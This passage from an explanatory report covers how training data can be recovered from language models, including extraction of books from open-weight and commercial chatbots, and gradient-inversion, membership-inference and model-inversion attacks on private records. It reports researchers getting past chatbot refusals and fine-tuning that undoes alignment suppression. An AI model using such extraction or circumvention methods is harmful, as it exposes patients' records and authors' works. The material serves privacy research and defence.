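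None of this predicts exactly which passages a model will store. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) say in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that researchers do not fully understand why models store some passages and not others.

### How researchers measure extraction

The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The model passes if it continues with exactly the other 50, about 38 words. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time.

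That version can miss text that the model has stored. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the model got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right but ranked the correct next token second, and the rest of its output diverged from the original. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Under that rule, the same model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so a user could expect to see it after about six tries.

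Researchers can calculate this probability without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the 50 tokens. The result is small unless nearly every token has a very high probability. Even at 90% per token, it is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Suppose the hospital's model, given "Ines Varga, 47," has a 1% chance of continuing with the rest of her note. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of getting the note at least once is about 63%. In general, if a passage has probability p of coming out on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of getting Varga's note. If the probability per try were 0.1%, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 tries would be less than 10%.

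Someone who gets 100 different replies may not know which one is real, but Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check sensitive details, for example by calling a phone number.

With no limit on tries, 9.04% of the Enron passages could be extracted from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, compared with 1.3% in the simple test. With only a few tries per passage, the share that would probably be extracted was below 1.3%. A strict limit on queries therefore gives some protection, but only if the operator keeps the weights private.

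A model could also produce a passage by luck or good guessing. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. Of these unseen emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied this method to 200 books and 14 models whose developers publish the weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested passages starting every ten characters in each book, and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

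Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3. But it had memorized practically all of *1984*, and the extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books. Each figure is the share of the book made up of passages that the model reproduces in a single try with at least the given probability.

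| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

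Llama 3.1 70B could generate a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from a few words of the first chapter. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, but it matters for data owners because some texts can be extracted in full even when little is extractable on average. If 0.6% of the hospital's text were extractable, that could mean a few words from many notes or 1,200 notes in full.

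Size explains only part of the difference between models. The two Llama models in the table are almost the same size, but the newer one stored far more of *Harry Potter*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similar-sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Nobody outside those companies knows exactly what their models trained on, so differences in the data may account for some of the gap.

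Longer prefixes can also extract more text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. An owner who tests a model only with short prefixes may therefore underestimate how much text it has memorized.

The method did not mistake unseen books for memorized ones when Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had more than a one in a quadrillion chance of being generated. That is about a trillion times below their threshold for counting a passage as memorized, so the threshold was probably high enough to miss some memorized text.

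### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a chatbot keep the weights to themselves and add safeguards, including training the model to refuse some requests and filtering its answers. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four such systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They reported their findings to the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

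The researchers tried fourteen books. Eleven were in copyright and two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were not. The fourteenth, a novel from July 2025, served as a check because it was too new for any of the models to have trained on. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words that came in the right order.

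Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past the refusals. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of continuing the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
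| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced almost all of *1984* and the two older books. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the models reproduced more than the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, or of the new novel.

The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and usually reported their most successful run, so these figures are not a general rate of extraction. They also warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each one.

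However, the figures are probably too low as a measure of what the weights hold. Ahmed and colleagues describe them as a loose lower bound. For example, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers recovered more text by starting again from the beginning of each chapter. A model that refuses to continue, or drifts away from the original, may still have the rest of the book stored.

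### Refusals can hide stored text

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this more directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's books and then looking for text from books by others. They used 81 test books in total. After being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 unrelated authors. Neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning data contained passages from those books, so the text must already have been in the weights.

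Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on computer-generated stories recovered very little. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training, so training on them again reactivated other text stored at that time.

Liu and colleagues report recovering up to 85–90% of some books, but they count matches as short as five words and pool them over 100 attempts at each excerpt. For the models fine-tuned on Murakami, these matches covered an average of 48.5% of a book by other authors, and more than three quarters of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. For some books the evidence is much stronger. Matches of more than 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman. Before fine-tuning,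 GPT-4o had produced no match longer than 26 words from any of the test books.

The clearest comparison comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from before and after training it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The earlier version covered up to 92% of a book. The later version covered only 10.5% to 24.5%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Meta's later training had mostly suppressed the text rather than removed it from the weights.

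If the hospital asks its finished model for patients' notes and the model refuses, the notes may still be recoverable from the weights. The company will hold the weights and can keep training them for ordinary reasons, such as adapting the model to another hospital's style. The model could then output some of the notes even though nobody is looking for them.

### How much a model can store

A model trained in the ordinary way can store only a limited amount of text. Morris and colleagues estimated the limit at 3.6 bits per weight by testing models on sets of random strings. A large enough model stored all of a small set. As the set grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights.

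Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per token. If storing a token took about 3 bits (a rough guess, since the model can already partly predict it), the weights would have room for about one token in 1,500. Most of the training data therefore cannot be in the weights word for word.

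One book takes up very little of this space. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has roughly 100,000 tokens, or 300,000 bits on the same guess. Llama 3.1 70B could hold 252 billion bits, almost a million times as much. The model can't store everything under this limit, but it could still store any particular text, and is more likely to store one that appears often.

Real text also contains patterns, which a model can use to predict a passage without storing it. Morris and colleagues distinguish storage from this kind of prediction by measuring how much better a model predicts a passage than a reference model that has learned the general patterns. On real text, the models mainly stored individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn more general patterns. With enough data and no duplicates, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never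 seen, so completions that looked like extraction came from general patterns.

Other experiments have produced figures below 3.6 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight when models had to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the pretrained model unchanged. For one model, its highest figure is 2 bits per adapter weight, though the true capacity may be higher because training was short.

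The limit on how much a model can memorize is too high to protect the hospital's notes. Five billion weights at 3.6 bits each can hold 2.25 GB, more than five times the size of the 200,000 notes. A pretrained model would already have used some of this capacity for other text, and it is unclear how much of that text fine-tuning could replace. An adapter would be safer in this respect. With 20 million weights at 2 bits each, it could hold 5 MB, enough for about 2,500 uncompressed notes, though leaking that many would still be serious.

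### From famous books to private records

Famous books are unusually easy to recover because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. Liu and colleagues found that the more ratings a book had on Goodreads, the more of its text tended to come out, with a correlation of 0.70. Hardly any of *Sandman Slim* came out of any model, and it is probably a better guide to what happens to a document that appears only a few times among trillions of training tokens. If Varga's note were in a huge web collection just once, it would probably be very hard to recover.

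But the hospital's model would train on a small collection, possibly several times. The 200,000 notes contain about 100 million tokens, or 0.02 for each of the model's five billion weights. Morris and colleagues say current language models train on at least 100 tokens per weight, and predict that at ratios that high, a standard membership inference attack does no better than guessing on an average passage.

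The attack works much better on models trained on less data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 against a model with 1.56 billion weights trained on 171 million short passages, and 0.96 against a model of the same size trained on only 19 million. These models were trained only on one collection, so the results may not carry over exactly to a pretrained model that the hospital fine-tunes. But they suggest that public models are a poor guide to how safe a model trained on 200,000 notes would be.

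Private records may also contain more repeated text than they seem to. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a patient with many admissions could have the same sentences in the data a dozen times. Removing duplicates before training would help, but the owner would have to look for copied passages as well as identical files.

The usual tests can also miss what matters most in a private record, because they check for 50 tokens in a row and Varga's diagnosis is two words. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97 even though no passage could be extracted. So even if a hospital finds no extractable notes, someone might still be able to tell whose notes were in the data. Differentially private training, which Google used for its VaultGemma model, limits both risks.

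### Whether the weights contain a copy

In November 2025, two courts reached different answers on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In Munich, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found that both the lyrics the model produced and the lyrics memorized in its weights could be infringing copies.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. The High Court found no copyright infringement in the UK because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained," a passage Liu and colleagues quote.

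Ahmed and colleagues listed the OpenAI ruling as under appeal in January 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

The Munich court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that Suno must pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a changed and slightly imperfect form. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model must contain a copy if the original can be recovered from it, which contradicts the Getty ruling.

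Part of the disagreement may be about evidence. Liu and colleagues think the English court might have decided differently if Getty had shown that the weights held copies. The book studies suggest that whether a model holds a copy can depend on the book, since Llama 3.1 70B holds nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues therefore doubt that a court could settle the question for all authors in one class action.

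Suppose the hospital's contract says that the company may take the trained model but no copies of the notes. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model that can reproduce Varga's note contains a copy of it, so the company could break the contract just by taking the model.

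## FlexOlmo: data owners who train at home and share the weights

A data owner that does the training itself never has to run an outsider's program. In FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, each owner trains one part of the model on its own computers and shares only that part's weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *FLEXOLMO* and test how much training text someone could recover from the result.

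### One module per owner

FlexOlmo starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, which Ai2 trained on a trillion tokens of web text. In each of the model's 32 layers, an attention part relates the tokens of a text to one another, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. FlexOlmo has one shared set of attention parts but gives every owner its own set of feedforward networks, called an expert module.

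A hospital that wanted to contribute would go through these steps:

1. It downloads the public model and makes a second copy of the feedforward networks.
2. It freezes the public model's weights so that they cannot change, and trains only the copy on its notes. The frozen original and the copy process the text together.
3. Along with the copy, it trains a router vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the kind of text the module is good for.
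4. It sends the module and the vector to whoever is assembling the model. The notes stay at the hospital.

The frozen public model matters because the owners never train together. Shi and colleagues found that modules trained without it diverged too much to combine well. With it, every module learns to work with the same model, and so indirectly with the other modules.

The assembled model uses the router vectors to choose modules for each token. It scores each module by multiplying the module's vector by the token's own list of numbers, position by position, and adding up the products. In the full version, the four highest-scoring modules process the token, and the model averages their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. If only two modules were active, and the hospital's scored 2 for "hemin" while the public one scored 1, the standard formula would weight them 73% and 27%. This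 routing works without further training, though the developer can improve the router by tuning it on public documents that resemble each owner's data.

The router vector reveals a little about the data. It starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 private documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, counts this as a leak. The owner then adjusts the vector during training, and an average over 1,000 of a clinic's notes reveals little about any single patient, though it might still show what kind of patients the clinic treats.

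To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and router vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Ai2 (2025) says that this keeps owners in control even after deployment, which is true if one organization runs the model and everyone else sends queries. But Ai2 put the weights of its own version online, so anyone who downloaded them still has the module after Ai2 deletes it from the official copy.

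### What the modules add

Shi and colleagues used seven collections of text, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private data. In a smaller experiment, they added three modules for maths, code and educational text to the public model and measured the average score on 24 tasks. They compared the result with single models trained on all four datasets together.

| Model | Average score |
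|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with three added modules | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data, same computing power, half as much data | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

Keeping the datasets apart therefore reduced performance somewhat, but only compared with a model that took twice as much computing power to train. With all seven modules, the average score across 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41%, but these averages rose by about 30% and 24%. The full version has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, so it takes more computing power to run than the public model.

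Most of the gain came in the subjects the added data covered. In the smaller experiment, the maths score rose from 8.1 to 50.7 and the coding score from 1.0 to 17.3, while the score on a group of general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.4 to 71.0. When an owner shares a module, what the data taught leaves with it, as intended. The hospital may be happy with that, but a drug company with secret trial results would not be.

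### The extraction test

Shi and colleagues tested for memorized text with 10,000 documents from the maths data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate the next 256, ten times. They counted a document as extracted if at least one of the ten attempts had a similarity of 0.9 or more to the original. Roughly, this means that changing at most a tenth of the characters would turn one text into the other.

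| Model | Extraction rate | Documents per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the maths data | 0.1% | 10 |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% | 160 |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert included | 0.7% | 70 |
| Control, deliberately overfitted on a small dataset | 60% | 6,000 |

The first row is a baseline. The public model "extracted" ten documents that it had never trained on, because some openings, such as the first lines of a multiplication table, make the rest easy to predict. If the other models also completed those ten documents, training on the maths data accounts for about 150 of the 160 extractions and 60 of the 70.

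The test can detect heavy memorization. When Shi and colleagues trained the control model on its small dataset 100 times, the test extracted most of the documents.

The combined model probably gave a lower rate than the maths expert because other modules also influence its output. That gives little protection against somebody who has the weights, because they can switch off the other added modules and query the maths module with only the public one. The 0.7% is therefore not a limit on what they can extract from the file.

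The test also used just ten attempts per document, so it could miss text that the model outputs only occasionally. Like the book tests, it detects long passages and would miss a single diagnosis.

Shi and colleagues think the maths rates are probably an upper bound, because the maths expert went through its data three times and the others only once. That is reasonable for their seven collections, which contain 10 to 200 billion tokens each, but the hospital's notes contain only about 100 million. Each FlexOlmo module trained on 50 billion tokens, which would take the hospital through its notes about 500 times. The hospital would presumably stop much earlier, but it would have to choose when carefully, since the control reached 60% after 100 passes.

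A module also has enough room to store the notes. FlexOlmo's total size implies roughly 4 billion weights per module. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, that many weights could hold more than four times as much text as the notes contain. *FlexMoRE* (2026) derived smaller modules from FlexOlmo's and kept or improved performance on most tests with a third of the memory. Smaller modules have less room for records, but a compressed module could still contain some of what the original had memorized.

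### What a low average means for one patient

If the maths rates of 0.7% and 1.6% applied to the hospital's 200,000 notes, they would amount to 1,400 and 3,200 notes. The hospital might accept that for routine notes about broken wrists, but it can't tell from the rate which notes are at risk.

Varga also cannot assume that her own risk is 0.7%. As the books showed, models memorize some texts much more than others. If doctors had copied parts of her note into later ones, her risk could be many times the average, and most other patients' risk would be below it. An average is much more useful to an owner who loses a little with each leaked document, such as a publisher with millions of similar articles, than to one for whom the leak of one particular document would be a disaster.

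But an owner who trains at home can check its own records rather than rely on an average. The hospital has both the notes and the finished module, so it can test every note instead of a sample, and make more attempts on the most sensitive ones. If it can extract Varga's note, it can remove the note and train again before sharing the module. Failing to extract the note would not prove that it is safe, since someone may later find a better method.

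By choosing its own training code, the hospital also protects itself from an outside programmer who hides records in the weights. It is still exposed to ordinary memorization and to tampering with the public model it starts from.

Shi and colleagues consider FlexOlmo suitable without changes for owners who can accept a small amount of leakage. For private or sensitive data, they recommend that owners train their modules with differential privacy before contributing them. Each owner can decide this separately, so a hospital could use differential privacy even if a newspaper did not. Shi and colleagues report no results for a module trained this way, so their experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain.

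### What federated updates add

A FlexOlmo owner sends its weights once, after training. In federated learning, the hospital sends an update in every round, and whoever receives the updates can study each one. The finished weights combine many small changes, while a single update may come from only a few notes.

Recovering the data from an update is called gradient inversion. The gradient is the list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction training moves each weight. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the basic method. The attacker, who knows the current weights, makes up a batch of data and calculates the gradient it would produce. The attacker then keeps adjusting the invented batch until its gradient matches the real one.

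The attacker would try different lengths of stay until one moved the single weight from 3 to 3.8, as Varga's record did. If the hospital averaged Varga's change with another patient's, many pairs of stays would fit equally well. But a real model has billions of weights, and each gives the attacker another number to match, so averaging over a few notes may not hide any of them.

Newer attacks on language models also use a shortcut from linear algebra. For many of the model's layers, the gradient has the form XᵀD, where X has a row of numbers for each token in the batch and D depends on the errors. Every column of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the rows of X. If each row has 4,096 numbers and the batch has 500 tokens, the mixtures cover at most 500 of 4,096 dimensions. The row for a token that was not in the batch will almost never lie in that space, so in the first layer an attacker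 can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose rows do. Once a batch has more than 4,096 tokens, the mixtures can cover the whole space, and the test may no longer rule out any tokens.

### Realistic batch sizes

Large batches therefore help, but less than data owners might hope. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) studied a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the updates. Their attack narrows down the vocabulary, builds candidate sentences, and looks for the set whose gradients add up most closely to the observed gradient. They scored the attack by how much of the original text it recovered in the right order, with 100 for a perfect copy.

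For batches of 16 film reviews and a model with 6 billion weights, the attack scored 76.4, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method tested. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews. It also recovered substantial information when the data holder took several training steps before sending an update, which is closer to how federated learning usually works.

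The reviews were up to 512 tokens long, about the same as one of the hospital's notes. If the hospital fine-tuned a model on 16 notes at a time and sent an update after each batch, its patients would be roughly as exposed as those reviewers. If it trained on all 200,000 notes before sending an update, that update would mix far more text than the largest batch Li and Li tested, which was 128 reviews, or at most about 65,000 tokens. Training a large model from scratch also involves bigger batches. Ai2 used 4 million tokens per batch for FlexOlmo's public model.

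Adding a little noise to the updates does not always stop these attacks. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, using texts of only 16 tokens. Without noise, their score for recovered tokens was 98.8 out of 100 for a single text and 92.2 for a batch of eight. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each number in the gradient, the scores fell to 71.1 and 19.4. An earlier attack failed completely with a hundredth of that noise.

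Noise and batching together were thus much more effective than either alone. The model's accuracy on a quiz stayed about the same until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest level that Kalikman and colleagues used against their attack. A hospital might therefore be able to add much more noise with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise alone falls short of full differential privacy, which also limits how much any one record can contribute to an update.

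Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. *SPEAR++* (2025) extended an attack on one type of layer to batches ten times larger, but says that the vulnerability of real systems "remains in dispute." For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) found that its improvements to existing attacks helped much less at batch sizes of 16 and 32 than at 1 and 4. But most of these tests use a single update, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points to attacks that combine what leaks over many rounds. Varga's note would normally go through training more than once, so the server would have several chances to recover it.

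### What secure aggregation hides

Data holders can hide their individual updates from the server with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of all the updates (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*).

In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If their updates are 0.8 and −0.3 and the secret number is 5.1, they send 5.9 and −5.4. Neither number alone reveals the update behind it, but they add up to the correct total of 0.5. With more hospitals, each pair agrees on its own secret number, and these numbers all cancel out in the sum.

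This makes gradient inversion harder, because the server has to separate the notes of all the hospitals. Even if it recovers a note, it may not know which hospital the note came from. The protection grows with the number of participants. With only two, neither is protected from the other, because a hospital that knows the total is 0.5 and its own update is −0.3 can work out that the other sent 0.8.

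Secure aggregation also depends on the server sending everyone the same model. Gong and colleagues describe an attack in which the server sends the normal model to one target and altered weights to everyone else. The altered weights make the other participants' updates zero, so the sum is the target's update. In another attack, the server gives each participant slightly different settings, which keep their contributions separate inside the sum. Participants could catch both attacks by comparing the models they receive, but that would not help against the attack Gong and colleagues themselves propose, which uses tampered training code.

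Secure aggregation also does nothing about what the shared model memorizes, so that model could still reproduce Varga's note after training.

FlexOlmo's owners cannot hide their modules in a sum like this, because the developer must keep each module separate to be able to remove it later. Any text that someone extracts from one module must have come from that owner's data or the public model's training data.

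## Health records: checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

A data owner who trains a model locally, as FlexOlmo's contributors do, can decide alone when it is safe to share. In a trusted research environment (TRE), outside researchers train the model and the environment's staff decide whether it may leave. Staff at British TREs have long decided whether to release tables and graphs, and since 2022 several projects have tried to work out how they should decide about trained models.

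### Checking a table and checking a model

Many British TREs follow the Five Safes, a list of things to control. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the main report of a project called GRAIMATTER, describes them roughly like this:

- Safe people: the researchers have training and permission to use the data.
- Safe projects: the data's owners have approved the project, and it benefits the public.
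- Safe data: the researchers get only the data they need, without names or other direct identifiers.
- Safe setting: the environment prevents unauthorized use.
- Safe outputs: staff check every result before it leaves.

Suppose a researcher wants to take a table of porphyria patients by age and sex out of the secure environment. If the table shows one woman aged 45 to 49, someone who knows she was in the hospital might recognize her. The checker therefore blanks out any count below a minimum, often five or ten. They may also have to hide a second number, because a reader could otherwise subtract the visible counts from the total to find the missing one.

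Researchers usually know about this rule in advance. In June 2025, a panel that advises NHS England, which runs England's health service, considered a study of deaths among former footballers. The panel's minutes, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), quote the applicants' promise to release only "aggregated information with small numbers suppressed."

The rule works because each number in a table describes a known group, and the checker can see how many people are in it. A weight in a neural network doesn't describe any group. Every patient's record may have changed it slightly, and a value such as 0.0173 doesn't show whether the weight helps to store one patient's details. A checker reading one weight per second would need almost four months to read even a small model with ten million weights, and would learn little from it. DARE UK found that people cannot tell by looking at a model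 whether it reveals personal data.

The output check also matters more when the result is a model, because once the weights leave the safe setting, people who have not been trained or approved may get hold of them.

### Three attacks on a small model

Since staff can't inspect the weights directly, they have to find out what an attacker could learn from the model. Suppose researchers train a small model on the records of 400 patients from the hospital's porphyria clinic. It uses a patient's age, number of admissions, blood pressure and smoking habits to estimate the chance of kidney disease within five years. Varga is one of the 400, and she developed kidney disease.

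An insurer that knows all these facts about Varga, but not that she has porphyria, could try membership inference:

1. The insurer enters Varga's details and notes the probability that the model gives to what actually happened to her. It is 96%.
2. The insurer needs to know how confident the model normally is about patients it didn't train on. It trains several similar models on other patients' data, so that it knows which records each model has seen. In these models, 80% of the seen patients get a probability above 90% for their real outcome, but only 10% of the unseen patients do.
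3. Varga's 96% is above that line, so the insurer concludes that she was probably in the training data.

The gap arises because a model trained on so few records can fit details specific to one patient. It then predicts that patient's outcome with more confidence than the general pattern justifies.

How sure the insurer can be depends on what it knew beforehand. If it already thought Varga had an even chance of being in the data, the result raises this to 89%. If it knew only that she was one of 10,000 people who had attended the hospital, the test would pick out 320 of the 400 clinic patients and 960 of the other 9,600. Varga would then have a 25% chance of being in the data, compared with 4% before the test.

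Everyone in the training data attended the porphyria clinic, so finding out that someone is in the data reveals their likely diagnosis, even though the model predicts only kidney disease. The addiction clinic's notes carry the same risk.

Attribute inference uses a model to guess a missing fact about someone. Suppose an acquaintance knows everything about Varga except whether she smokes. The model gives her a 96% chance of kidney disease if the acquaintance enters her as a smoker and 74% if he or she enters her as a non-smoker. Since Varga has kidney disease, "smoker" is the better guess.

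Part of that difference may come from a medical pattern that the other patients share. If the researchers trained the model without Varga's record and it gave 80% and 72%, then 8 of the 22 percentage points come from that pattern and the other 14 come from her record. DARE UK counts attribute inference as a disclosure risk only when the attacker learns more than the overall pattern in the data would reveal.

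Model inversion can start without any facts about a patient. The attacker makes up a record and calculates which changes to it would most increase the predicted chance of kidney disease. The attacker makes those changes and repeats the process until the prediction stops rising. This resembles training, except that it changes the record instead of the model's weights.

Inversion usually produces a composite, such as a 75-year-old heavy smoker with extremely high blood pressure, who may not resemble any real patient. It is more dangerous when a category contains only one person. A face-recognition model has a separate category for each person, so the image that best fits a category may look like that person. Similarly, if a model predicts hundreds of diseases and only one patient in the training data had one of them, the result for that disease might resemble her record.

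### Models that contain their records

Some model files contain patient records, so no attack is needed to get them out. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by finding, say, the five past patients most similar to the new one and counting how many of them developed the disease. It needs all 400 patients' records to do this, so they are stored in the file, where anyone who opens it can read them.

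A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who did and did not develop kidney disease. The records closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, and the model file normally stores exact copies of them. These records often belong to unusual patients, such as a young non-smoker who became ill.

DARE UK calls models that store training records "instance-based models". They are easy to handle once staff recognise them. Researchers can sometimes reduce a simple support vector machine to one weight per input and delete the stored records. In other cases, they can alter the records at random before training, so that the model file contains only the altered versions.

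### Limits before training, attacks afterwards

The GRAIMATTER researchers considered three kinds of danger: honest researchers who save records in a model by mistake, dishonest ones who hide them there, and outsiders who attack the model after its release. They recommend that applicants discuss the risk with the TRE when they apply for the data. They also recommend that the TRE permanently withhold some records from applicants, because staff will later need patients the model has not seen to run a membership test.

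During training, researchers can use "safe wrappers," which are versions of common training programs that check for risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they smoke and whether they are over 60, and makes one prediction for everyone in the same group. If a group contains only Varga, its prediction is what happened to her. A wrapper could require at least five patients in every group, much like the rule about small counts in a table.

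A neural network has no such groups to count. For models with so many weights that they might memorize records, DARE UK recommends extra controls, such as training on aggregated data or with differential privacy. It accepts that safer models will predict less accurately, and lets researchers judge whether a safe version is still useful. It also advises TREs to treat synthetic data as personal data, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's claim that its synthetic tables are irreversibly de-identified.

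When the researchers ask to take the model out, staff attack it themselves. SACRO-ML, a set of free tools that grew out of this work, automates the attacks. For membership inference, staff give the tool the model, the training records and the records held back from training. The tool collects the model's probabilities for both sets of records and trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. The attack's score runs from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack.

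The test deliberately gives the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have. The tool can use the actual records to measure how the model treats patients who were in the training data and patients who weren't, while a real insurer would have to guess at this difference by building models of its own. If the attack fails even with this advantage, a real attacker using the same method will probably fail too.

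Staff can then release the model, refuse, or ask the researchers to train it again. They can also release it with limits on queries, in which case DARE UK wants an outside party to test those limits and a contract to assign responsibility for them. The TRE should keep a copy of the software that produced the model so it can reproduce the model in an audit. A released model may count as personal data, so data protection law may still apply to it.

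All this takes skills that many TREs don't have. DARE UK suggests TREs train their staff, charge researchers for the extra work, and consider outsourcing the most technical parts.

### What passing a simulated attack proves

Passing the check shows that the attacks tested, with the settings used, did not work well on this model. Staff can be fairly confident that a careless researcher has not produced a badly overfitted model, but somebody may invent a better attack after the weights have left the secure environment.

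The average score can also hide a few patients who are completely exposed. Suppose a TRE trains a model on 10,000 patients and holds back another 10,000. The model treats 9,950 of the training patients the same as the unseen ones, but gives the other 50 a higher probability than it gives any unseen patient. The score is 0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.5025, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet an attacker who sets a strict enough threshold could identify all 50 as training patients without a mistake.

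Those 50 would probably be the patients with the most unusual records. Staff can look for them by counting how many training patients the attack identifies when it produces almost no false positives. They can also retrain the model without a particular patient and measure how much its predictions about that patient change. Retraining takes little compute for a model trained on 400 patients, but a great deal for a large one.

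Membership tests are also unlikely to find records that a dishonest researcher has hidden in the spare digits of the weights. And they don't show what the model reveals about groups. DARE UK gives the example of a model revealing that all men aged 45 to 55 who came for treatment had traces of cocaine.

Two releases can also reveal more together than either does alone. If a TRE releases a model, adds one patient's record and releases a new version, an attacker can compare the two versions to learn about that patient. The GRAIMATTER researchers did not address this problem or models that start from weights trained elsewhere. The hospital's drafting model would start from such weights, so their recommendations don't fully cover it.

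### From GRAIMATTER to RELEASE-AI

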